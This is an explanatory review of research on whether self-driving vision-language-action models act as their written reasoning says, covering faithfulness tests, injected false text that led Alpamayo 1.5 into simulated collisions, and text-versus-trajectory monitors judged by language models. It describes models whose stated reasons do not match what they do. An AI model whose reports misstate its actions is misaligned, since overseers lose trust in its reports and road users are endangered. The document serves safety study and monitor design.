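Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is about what chance would produce. For Alpamayo 1.5, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by one centimeter. Bends in the road may explain much of this mismatch. Alpamayo's stated reasoning often describes nudges, which are small shifts within or near the lane. If a car nudges half a meter to the right while the road curves left, its path can end several meters to the left of its original heading, and the test counts that as a contradiction. With about 75 endpoints on each side, scattered over several meters by the shape of the road, a typical half-meter shift could go undetected.

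Mayumu and colleagues scored Alpamayo-R1's nudges as 100 percent consistent on clips from the same NVIDIA dataset. That isn't reassuring either, because the physical rules they set out cover stopping, slowing and turning, so every nudge may have passed automatically. The true rate could lie anywhere between these results, and finding it would require measuring the car's position relative to its lane.

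### Why a test in simulation found strong influence

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ride-hailing company Uber, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers tested the model in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could replace its text at every step and let the simulated car drive on. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text in the same way, and the predicted path didn't change at all.

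On an empty road, false text about a stopped car held Alpamayo 1.5 back by 20 meters within six seconds, and false text about a pedestrian held it back by 15. The researchers then put real obstacles on the road, for which the model had always stopped, and gave it text saying the road was clear and it should accelerate. This text had more effect when the obstacle was less obvious in the images. The model hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and one in the center of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a stopped car that filled the lane.

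ORION showed the opposite pattern to Alpamayo. Its text and speed agreed clearly more often, in 74 to 100 percent of cases across all scenarios and distances, but the meaning of the text contributed little to that agreement. One passage of ORION's own text associated with braking shortened the distance it planned to travel in three seconds by 0.44 meters on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 meters.

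The two studies agree that text affects ORION but that the text's meaning mostly doesn't. They also partly agree on Alpamayo 1.5, which was the model most sensitive to meaning in the experiments by Manalu and colleagues too. The remaining question is why the influence looks modest in one study and strong enough to cause collisions in the other.

Repetition is probably the main reason. In a single plan, the false text about a stopped car shortened Alpamayo 1.5's travel over the next two seconds by only 0.39 meters, a change no more dramatic than the shifts that Manalu and colleagues measured. They measured only single plans because their tests were "open-loop", meaning that the model plans from a recording and the car never moves. In Uber's "closed-loop" simulation, the slightly shorter plan slowed the car, the next plan started from the lower speed, and the text again called for braking.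 After six seconds, the reduction in distance traveled had grown to 20 meters.

The roads differed too. Images of an empty road contain little evidence to counter the text, while images of a recorded street show a lead vehicle, lane markings and other evidence for a particular path. Nguyen and colleagues note that CARLA's artificial images are unlike anything in Alpamayo's training. This probably weakens its vision and gives the text more weight than it would have on a real street, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. They also changed speed rather than direction, which keeps bends in the road from affecting the measurement.

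Two other results seem at first to conflict with Uber's. When Wagner and colleagues turned up the randomness of both Alpamayo models until their text was gibberish, the paths stayed largely sensible. But gibberish gives the decoder no instruction to follow, so it can rely on the images instead, whereas "the road is clear" is a coherent instruction to do the wrong thing. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) did use coherent text in *CausalDriveBench*, giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, and its path stayed the same. However, they tested only one scene, and its images may have left little doubt.

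When a vehicle's stated reasoning affects its path, the reasoning is more useful as an explanation, but a false statement that the road is empty can cause a collision. The meaning of ORION's stated reasons has little effect on its driving, so mistakes in them are less dangerous, but the reasons also explain little of what it does.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a mostly harmless disagreement. They counted text and motion as agreeing if any reasonable readings of the two overlapped, but Alpamayo 1.5 still agreed with its text only 13 percent of the time when it was 10 to 20 meters from a car blocking its lane. It had braked early and was already crawling, while its text still called for slowing down. A disagreement rate that includes such cases is of little use for judging danger until someone separates them from the failures to stop.

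### Useful text and faithful text

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. A reasoning trace can be functional without being faithful.

One annotator compared 200 pairs of answers from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The training often brought the path closer to the human driver's even where the explanation had stayed the same or become worse, so better driving doesn't prove that the stated reasons are better. We can't tell from this comparison how much the text contributes, because it relied on one person's judgment and some categories had few examples.

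Foutter and colleagues also tested which steps between image and motion fail in their own driving model. The model writes a scene description, a justification and a named maneuver before it plans a path. An AI grader, Google's Gemini, checked each step on about 20,000 German scenes. After supervised training alone, the description fitted the scene in 48 percent of cases, the named maneuver fitted the justification in 95 percent, and the path carried out the named maneuver in 60 percent. All the checks passed in only 28 percent of cases. The model therefore failed mainly at describing the scene and at carrying out the maneuver it had named. Human annotators mostly agreed with the grader, though less so on the steps that require looking at the scene.

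They prove that a model whose every step depends on the one before would pass all such checks, if the grader made no mistakes. So a failed check is evidence against faithfulness, but a pass does not establish it.

Evidence is mixed on whether the text helps the model drive. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, ran Alpamayo-R1 with and without its text on 1,996 scenes. With the text, its paths were 11.8 percent closer to the human driver's. Wagner and colleagues hid the text from the path decoders of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 and found that both models drove slightly better without it, though by little more than the variation between runs. Both findings may be right, because the older model may depend more on having some text there. In the editing experiments, Alpamayo-R1 reacted to the deletion of its text and Alpamayo 1.5 did not. The methods also differ.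 Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the text by limiting it to one token, which they acknowledge changes more than the reasoning.

Chembu and colleagues asked the related question of whether a model that drives well understands why. When a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk and a van parked at the roadside, the light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if she stepped out, and the van doesn't matter. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions of this kind. The best model got 70.6 percent right, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

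Alpamayo 1.5 was one of the four, scoring 36.9 percent, which is 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason2, the general model with the same language network. Part of the gap may come from answer format, since Alpamayo was trained to give one-sentence explanations and the test marks any answer it cannot parse as wrong. Across all 13 models, quiz scores and path accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). Thirteen models is a small sample, but if good driving required good answers to such questions, some positive correlation should have appeared.

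### Disturbed cameras and altered scenes

The stated reasoning could still be useful as a warning, even if it doesn't steer the car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog, darkness or glare to Alpamayo-R1's input images and compared the results with its output on clean images. The path moved 21.8 meters when the disturbance changed the explanation and 4.1 meters when it didn't, a 5.3-fold difference. Those figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so the typical shift at any one point was about 2.7 meters, against 0.5 when the explanation stayed the same.

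The paper suggests that a change in the explanation could alert a monitor to an unreliable path. It might, but the result doesn't show that the explanation changed the path. Fog that hides a lead vehicle can change the explanation and the path separately, as the instruction "Turn Left" did for AutoVLA. The monitor would also raise many false alarms, because any changed word counted as a new explanation. Darkness changed 39 percent of explanations but raised the average error by only 5 centimeters.

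It would also miss cases. Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered part of them. In 14.3 percent of runs, Alpamayo-R1's path changed while its explanation stayed word for word the same, which they call a silent failure. In another 83.4 percent both changed, which they class as faithful. But when they changed only the random seed and left the images untouched, 88 of the 100 clips produced differing explanations, so much of the joint change may be chance unless the blurred runs used the same random draws as the clear ones.

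A more direct test is to erase from the video the object that a model gave as its reason, as Manalu and colleagues did. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text does respond to the camera input, but the path did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote "nudge left" because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of this but do not report how often it happens.

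Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add sudden hazards to 66 street scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars in the wrong lane. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 17 percent of scenes, and its path was appropriate in 15 percent. Both were appropriate and consistent with each other in only 4.6 percent, or about three scenes. The best of the three models the researchers trained themselves achieved this in 7.6 percent, or five scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a fallen cyclist but steered without slowing down.

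The low scores are alarming if they carry over to real hazards, but that is uncertain. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, and Gemini generated the hazards and graded the responses. The difference between three scenes and five is also too small to rank the models.

### From test scenes to fleets

None of these rates estimates how often a car on the road acts against its stated reasoning. Wagner and colleagues selected unusual scenes, whereas in routine driving text and path agree almost by default. A rate per mile of ordinary driving would therefore be much lower, and would understate how often the two disagree in the rare situations where the reason matters.

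Most of the studies also scored a single plan from a recording. A moving car keeps replacing its plan and drives only the beginning of each one, so a contradiction in the fourth second of a plan may be gone before the car gets there. But small errors can also build up, as Uber's simulation shows. These open-loop scores can't distinguish between the two outcomes, and even the German driving score, designed to approximate a simulation, has a correlation of only 0.59 with a closed-loop score.

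The researchers tested models without the separate safety software that a company may run alongside them, such as the trajectory checks Waymo describes. None of them tested Li Auto's production model or the software of a working robotaxi service. Measuring how often the stated and driven maneuvers disagree across a fleet would require the text and the planned path from the same moment, over many ordinary miles, and a record of what the car then did.

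## Can a mismatch be caught or prevented before the car moves?

Software can catch many mismatches before a car acts on them, but the checks researchers have tested are too slow or raise too many false alarms to control a car on their own. Developers can also train a model so that its planned path nearly always matches the maneuver it states in text, but the car then follows the text even when the text is wrong. A third option is to ignore the text and test the planned path against physical limits. This works only if the car has detected the hazard and has an accurate estimate of how well it can brake.

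### Checking the text, then the path

Comparing a path with its text is useful only if the text describes something the car should do. Suppose a model writes that it will keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle is in the next lane. A path that departs from the text may then be better. *Drive the Thoughts*, a study from the University of Virginia, therefore checks whether the reasoning trace is reliable before checking whether the trajectory follows it.

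A reasoning trace is reliable only if the camera images support every fact in it, the chosen maneuver is safe in the actual scene, and the facts plausibly justify that maneuver. A trace with a plan to yield to a merging vehicle by moving into its lane fails the last condition.

The researchers applied this test to DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 text-and-trajectory pairs collected from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Annotators judged each reasoning trace without looking at the trajectory. They found 50 traces (33.3 percent) unreliable, 43 of them because the images did not support a stated fact. Traces about keeping the lane passed in 61 of 75 cases, but traces about changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42, and traces about yielding in 3 of 8. The traces were therefore less reliable when the model had to work out the lane layout, its route or whether there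 was a gap in traffic. For 26 of the 100 reliable traces, the trajectory did not carry out the stated maneuver.

The researchers built three monitors to detect those 26 automatically and scored each by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches that the monitor catches, and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. The simplest monitor matches phrases in the text to fixed labels for the motion, much like the reward in Alpamayo's training, and scored 0.38. The second gives the text and the raw trajectory to a judge, usually a language model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. This monitor scored between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on which of four judges it used.

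The third monitor also gives the judge the trajectory's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. This raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin on a road that curved right. Its path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading, so the second monitor flagged a contradiction. Relative to the lane, however, the car had moved left as planned, from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left of it.

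With the best judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the lane-aware monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without the lane information, the same judge caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15. Some errors remain because the monitor has no measurements of other vehicles, so it cannot check whether a car is keeping its distance.

These results depend on first removing the unreliable traces, which people did by hand in the study. A car would need software to do this, and the researchers leave developing it to future work.

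### What a perfect check would stop

The annotators also marked whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car drove it. For the 100 pairs with reliable text, the counts were:

| | Unsafe trajectory | Safe trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not carry out the text | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path carries out the text | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

A perfect consistency check that blocked every mismatch would stop 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, but it would also interrupt 19 safe ones. A dangerous path can pass the check if the car carries out a sensible maneuver badly, for example by nudging left as stated but going too far.

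The best real monitor already comes close to this, raising alarms on the same 7 unsafe plans and on 18 safe ones. Most mismatches in this set are harmless, so detecting them better would do little to reduce needless interruptions.

The 50 pairs with unreliable text contain another 8 unsafe trajectories. If the car also treated all unreliable text as an alarm, and made no mistakes in doing so, it would catch 15 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the whole set. But it would also interrupt 61 of the 133 safe ones, nearly half.

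None of these figures is a rate for driving on the road. The researchers picked scenes to cover 40 categories, including different road layouts, weather and traffic, and then favored simulated drives whose text showed maneuvers or reasons they had not yet collected, so rare situations are much more common in the set than on an ordinary trip. One annotator labeled most of the pairs. With only nine unsafe trajectories, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for 7 out of 9 runs from about 40 to 97 percent.

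The share of alarms that are correct also depends heavily on how common unsafe plans are. In the test, 9 percent of the plans were unsafe, and 7 of the best monitor's 25 alarms were correct. Suppose only one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor flagged safe and unsafe plans at the same rates as in the test. In 1,000 plans, it would raise about 198 false alarms and, on average, less than one correct alarm, so only about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

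Ordinary roads should produce fewer false alarms per plan than these scenes did. But a model that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second alarm, which takes only a tenth of a second. The researchers tested this with a small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, on the 92 pairs that had enough earlier plans. Requiring two consecutive plans to fail raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 percent.

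The judge's delay is a bigger obstacle. With lane information, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged only 7 of the 74 matching pairs, but it typically took 3.75 seconds to reach a verdict. In that time, the hypothetical robotaxi approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph would travel about 42 meters. Jev 1.14, a model that selects an answer without writing text, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74. The researchers did not time Opus 5.5. Monitoring every plan would require a judge about as accurate as the best one tested and as fast as Jev.

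### Making the path follow the text

A more direct approach is to discard the model's own path and have a conventional controller carry out the stated maneuver. Wagner and colleagues did this by using a kinematic model to turn stated actions into paths. The car's maneuver then matches the stated one by design, but the driving can only be as good as the text. In that test, both Alpamayo models scored worse than they did with their own paths.

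Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, plans a looser connection between reasoning and driving. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a slow reasoning layer that changes the priorities of a faster planner, for instance by making it avoid overtaking or prefer to yield. The planner still computes the trajectory in real time. A mistake in the slow layer therefore affects the car less directly, but it is harder to test whether a path reflects a general preference for caution than to test whether the car stops.

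*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) keeps a learned planner and trains it to follow the stated decision. A language model chooses whether the car should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and gives a stopping distance for a stop or a final speed for the other choices. The system converts this decision into a code, which the planner receives along with its own information about the scene. A fixed rule can classify any trajectory as one of the four choices. If the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, the trajectory counts as a stop. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing down or accelerating, and a smaller change counts as keeping speed.

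A planner can receive a decision and still not use it. In recorded driving, each scene x comes with one human path and therefore one correct decision, c(x). For any planner P(x, c) that computes a path from a scene and a decision, there is a second planner, P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x)), that ignores the decision it receives and computes c(x) from the scene. The two make the same errors on recorded driving, so training on those recordings doesn't favor the planner that uses the decision it receives.

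Zhang and colleagues solve this problem by adding alternative versions of each expert drive to the planner's training data. They keep the driver's route but vary the speed so that the car stops, slows down, keeps its speed or accelerates. They exclude versions in which the car collides with other road users or breaks certain traffic rules. Because the scene is the same in each version, the planner has to use the decision to determine which one to produce.

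After this training, when the researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive, its trajectory followed that decision in at least 99 percent of frames. The trajectory of MindDrive, the model Commit2Drive is built on, did so in 27 to 30 percent. When Commit2Drive was trained without the alternative versions, its trajectory followed every forced decision in only 32 percent of frames.

In simulated driving, Commit2Drive's planned trajectory contradicted its decision in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 83.5 percent for MindDrive. The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because MindDrive's most common contradiction was planning to accelerate after stating that it would maintain speed. For decisions about whether to yield, which matter more for safety, the rates were 0.8 percent for Commit2Drive and 19.8 percent for MindDrive. Commit2Drive's figures come from only ten routes, but MindDrive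 did about as badly on those ten as it did overall.

Better agreement between stated reasoning and action did not make the driving worse. Commit2Drive scored 78.5 for driving, while MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same hardware and 78.0 in its own publication.

However, wrong decisions can lead to more collisions. On recorded scenes, 0.50 percent of the planned paths led to a collision when the researchers supplied the correct decision, compared with 1.31 percent when an earlier version of the language model chose the decision. For the planner trained without alternatives, which depended much less on the decision, the rates were 1.08 and 1.16 percent. Following the decision closely therefore roughly halved collisions when the decision was correct, but did not reduce them when the model made the decision. The difference between 1.16 and 1.31 percent is too small to show that it increased them,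 especially since the researchers trained the less dependent planner only once.

The commitment is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers speed but not steering. A model could still write "nudge right" and go left. Zhang and colleagues note that training makes agreement between reasoning and action likely but does not guarantee it. Their fixed rule could catch the remaining contradictions while the car drives, but they did not use it that way.

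The commitment also doesn't last beyond a single plan. Over the next few seconds, the car's actual motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4 percent of frames, mainly because the model kept making new decisions. A car might state that it will stop and then replace that decision half a second later, so someone reading its log would need to see the whole sequence.

A planner that reliably follows a language model's decisions can also follow decisions from another source. Zhang and colleagues added simple rules for red lights and imminent collisions that overrode the model's decision, and the planner followed 7,372 of 7,375 overrides. These rules did not improve the driving, as the driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

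Another way to connect text and motion is to have the text state facts and let the planner choose the maneuver. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) used a separate vision-language model to list facts such as the color of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A planner proposed 32 paths, and fixed rules removed any path that conflicted with the list, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light. An engineer can trace each removal to a particular fact.

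This check raised the planner's score on a difficult benchmark by 2.4 points. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that changed the path in the same frames without using the facts, but that difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the check beat its control by 3.6 points, a statistically clear difference. The quality of the facts is probably the main limitation, since the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images. The check also can't prevent a violation when all 32 paths break a rule, because the car then drives the planner's original choice.

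### Testing the path without the text

A car can also reject a dangerous path without knowing what the model wrote. The best-known set of limits for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns common-sense rules of careful driving into mathematics, including rules about cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. It aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because no car can guarantee that others won't hit it.

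The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind may still be accelerating during its response time. The minimum safe gap is then

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be sure of achieving, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

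*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives an example in which both cars travel at 25 m/s (56 mph). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates at up to 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at 1 g. The formula gives a minimum following distance of 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 meters. A monitor could reject any plan that brings the car closer than this, whether the stated reasoning is "keep distance" or "accelerate".

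If the gap becomes too small, RSS requires that, after the response time, the rear car brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if their assumptions about braking hold and the front car does not reverse.

Those assumptions are the weak point. On ice, where the rear car may manage only 0.05 g, the safe gap in the example grows to 695 meters. A car that assumed dry pavement would therefore follow too closely on ice, but always keeping a 695-meter gap would make it useless in traffic. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own limits, but the car still has to recognize which set applies.

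Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula misses. It compares where the two cars stop, so a rear car with better brakes could pass the test yet hit the front car while both were still braking. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder, and they extend the formula to cover it.

A physical check also depends on detecting the hazard. If the check's object-detection software misses a pedestrian, a path through the crosswalk passes the check. The driving model might still write "stop for the pedestrian", and the mismatch between that text and the path would then be the only warning. But if the text relies on the same faulty detection as the check, comparing it with the path adds no protection.

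*Drive the Thoughts* includes a limited comparison of the two approaches. A monitor that raised an alarm when another road user was within about two seconds' travel caught 4 of the 9 unsafe plans, with 33 false alarms. The best text-based monitor caught 7, with 18 false alarms. But the two-second monitor is far cruder than RSS, and the simulator did not provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger monitors need. The result shows that the text contains useful information, but not that checking the text works better than a good physical check.

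### What should the car do after an alarm?

A car cannot safely resolve a mismatch by always following its stated reasoning or always following its planned path, because neither is consistently better. Stopping instead can also hurt people. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian as it pulled over after a crash.

Hard braking also creates a risk of being hit from behind, which the RSS formula can estimate. A person following a robotaxi at 56 mph with a two-second gap is 50 meters behind it. If the robotaxi brakes at 1 g, and the person takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.6 g, they would need a gap of about 59 meters to avoid hitting it. If the robotaxi brakes at 0.3 g instead, the 50-meter gap shrinks by only about seven meters. Gentle braking is the better response when an alarm might be false and there is room ahead.

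*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next three seconds, and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. It also counts a standstill as a hazard when no sign or light requires it. After repeated warnings, a rule-based driver takes over, steers around obstacles and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. It returns control only after the original model has produced a series of safe plans.

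In simulation, the backup driver prevented 64.38 percent of the violations by three driving models that do not write out their reasons. It does not prevent every violation, but it gives the car an alternative to stopping in its lane.

How the car responds to a mismatch between text and path should depend on how strong the evidence is. When the judges in *Drive the Thoughts* flagged only the clearest contradictions, 77 to 88 percent of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 27 to 42 percent of the mismatches. The paper suggests that alarms at this setting could trigger a fallback maneuver, while a more sensitive setting could mark plans for engineers to review later. When the evidence is of intermediate strength, the car could ask the model for a new plan, which takes Alpamayo-R1 about a tenth of a second, and slow down gently if the contradiction persists. *Drive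 the Thoughts* tested its monitors only on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether acting on such alarms would prevent more crashes than it causes.

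## What must a safety case show, and can recorded reasoning support it?

A safety case must show why its evidence justifies a particular claim about a particular vehicle in the conditions where it will drive. Reasoning traces are weak evidence that a car will behave safely, because a car can output "stop for the pedestrian" and drive on, or stop for some other reason. They are more useful for finding hazards, sorting incidents and noticing changes between software versions. Crash records are stronger evidence and now show large reductions in injuries, but they provide little evidence about deaths and mostly come from software that has since changed.

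### Claims, arguments and evidence

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) describe Waymo's method for building a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, and note that other industries often made safety cases only after a disaster.

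A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians in crosswalks". Evidence includes test results, audits and driving records, and the argument is the explanation of why that evidence supports the claim. For example, a thousand successful stops on a dry test track support a claim about rainy streets only if someone can show that rain doesn't impair detection or braking. In a presentation, Aurora (2021), which develops driverless trucks, called an argument without evidence "baseless" and evidence without an argument "trivial".

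"Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers can measure a failure rate, but they can't determine from it what rate people should accept, so a safety case needs an acceptance criterion, such as "yields at least as reliably as an attentive human driver". It also needs a validation target, the value that would show the car meets the criterion, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 encounters.

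### What the standards add

Five documents cover different parts of the problem:

| Document | What it covers | Example at a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The brake controller fails |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault, from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse | The cameras work, but the software does not recognize a pedestrian carrying a large box |
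| UL 4600 | The safety case, including topics it has to address | The argument never considers wheelchair users |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, including its data, testing and safety argument | The training images show few pedestrians at night |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of a complete ADS | Detection and braking each pass their own tests, but together they respond too late |

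A mismatch between a reasoning trace and a trajectory usually falls under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, because nothing in the car has broken. The network is computing what its training led it to compute. A backup computer, a common protection against faults, would not help if it ran the same network.

None of these documents sets a numerical threshold for when a robotaxi is safe enough. UL 4600 lists topics to consider but leaves the form of the argument open. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should justify putting vehicles on the road.

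### How Aurora and Waymo make their cases

Aurora's safety case starts from the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and divides it into five narrower claims. The vehicle must be safe in normal operation, safe when something fails, and safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also correct the safety problems it finds, and be trustworthy. Aurora keeps dividing these claims until a team can produce evidence for each one. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims in its safety case for driving with an operator aboard and almost 500 in the one for driving without an operator.

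A board of Aurora's senior leaders decides whether the safety case is complete. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when the system fails a requirement, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have the board accept the risk.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review each software release. Two are directly relevant to crosswalks. For traffic rules, Waymo turns each rule into testable requirements, sets minimum scores for groups of test scenarios, and compares predicted performance with targets, such as a success rate per encounter. For pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, it reviews notable events from all the other criteria together.

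Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticized safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. In its 2023 paper, Waymo addresses this by giving every argument a column for limitations and another for counterarguments. People who did not develop the testing methods write the case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should help only if somebody thinks of the right objection. If an argument relies on a reasoning trace to explain why a car stopped, the counterargument column ought to include the possibility that the car would have stopped without the sentence giving that reason.

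The objection to self-assessment is harder to answer, since both companies' own leaders approve their releases. Waymo has published its criteria but not its numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets are or how narrowly a release passed. Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and then on minimum values. Proposed US legislation would require safety cases, but that alone would not make the assessment independent.

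Aurora has given outsiders more access to its safety case. It shared the case with federal and Texas agencies before removing its operators, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*. In 2026 it hired Edge Case, a safety consultancy, for a three-month audit. The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole case, checked a sample of claims they had chosen, and reached favorable conclusions. However, Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he does not help select projects or influence reports, but an auditor without that connection would be more convincing.

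### A safety case for one crosswalk rule

For the invented robotaxi, suppose the claim is that it yields to pedestrians in crosswalks throughout its operational design domain. "Yields" needs a definition that a test can apply. One possibility is that nobody who is in the crosswalk, or stepping into it, has to stop, hurry or change course because of the car. A small safety case might then look like this:

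| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The definition fits local law and the people who use the crossings | Legal review and street surveys | It overlooks children or people on scooters |
| The car detects these pedestrians in time to yield | Comparison with labeled recordings | The labelers missed the same people as the software |
| After detecting them, it plans a path that yields | Simulation, track tests and recorded encounters | The simulated pedestrians are too predictable |
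| It carries out that path, even after a fault | Brake tests and deliberately induced failures | The real road is more slippery than the track |
| The company finds and corrects failures in service | Monitoring and incident investigations | Nobody reports the near misses |

The overall claim needs all five. If detection, planning and braking each succeed in 99.9 percent of encounters and fail independently, about three encounters in 1,000 will go wrong.

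The company might also offer the model's reasoning traces as evidence for the claims about detection and planning. Suppose its logs contain 10,000 crosswalk encounters, and the trace for each one includes "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk".

If the company has checked only the text, its argument depends on the car moving as the text describes. The argument fails when the trajectory does not follow the text, as happened in many of the runs in which Alpamayo-R1 announced a stop. The company can avoid this problem by measuring the motion, but then the motion is the evidence for the planning claim, and the text adds little.

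Suppose the company checks and finds that the robotaxi did stop all 10,000 times. The company still needs to argue that it will stop at the next crosswalk. If the traces are unfaithful, the stops may have had another cause. In 9,950 of the encounters, say, a red light or a braking car ahead would have stopped the robotaxi anyway. Only the other 50 show what it does when the pedestrian is the sole reason to stop.

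The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of informative encounters. If a car has a probability p of failing in each encounter, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n, the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. The bound is about 6 percent with 50 informative encounters, 200 times the 0.03 percent bound with 10,000.

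The company cannot use unfaithful traces to identify which 50 encounters to count, because all 10,000 contain the same sentence. It would have to use records of traffic lights and other vehicles. It could also replay the scenes in simulation without the pedestrian. If the car still stops, its stopping did not depend on the pedestrian.

The text is also doubtful evidence of what the model detected. Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1's text omitted a pedestrian in 94 of 282 runs, or a third, and counted these as missed pedestrians. But they included anyone up to 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 meters to either side. A one-sentence explanation need not mention somebody on the sidewalk behind the car, so an omission does not show that the model failed to detect the person. Even when the text mentions a pedestrian, the part of the network computing the trajectory may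 not have taken that person into account.

A survey by Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, is more optimistic and lists chain-of-thought reasoning among the "safety guardrail technologies" for driving models. Reasoning fits that description only if the text constrains the car's motion. A planner like Commit2Drive's comes closer to meeting this condition because it nearly always follows a stated decision about speed. Its recorded decisions would be better evidence for the planning claim, but not for detection, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian can state "keep speed" and follow that decision.

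### What reasoning traces can support

Traces are an easy way to find hazards. Engineers could search millions of them for unusual situations, such as a pedestrian walking a bicycle out from behind a bus, then watch the video and add the real ones to their tests. A false trace wastes some time but does not weaken the safety case, because the video is the evidence. The search can't show that the list of hazards is complete, since a hazard the model fails to detect may not appear in its trace.

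Recorded reasoning can also help engineers sort incidents. When a car fails to yield to a pedestrian, an engineer might first examine the step from text to trajectory if the text mentions her, or detection if it doesn't. The fault may lie elsewhere, so the investigation still needs the sensor data and, where possible, a rerun of the model with its text or images changed.

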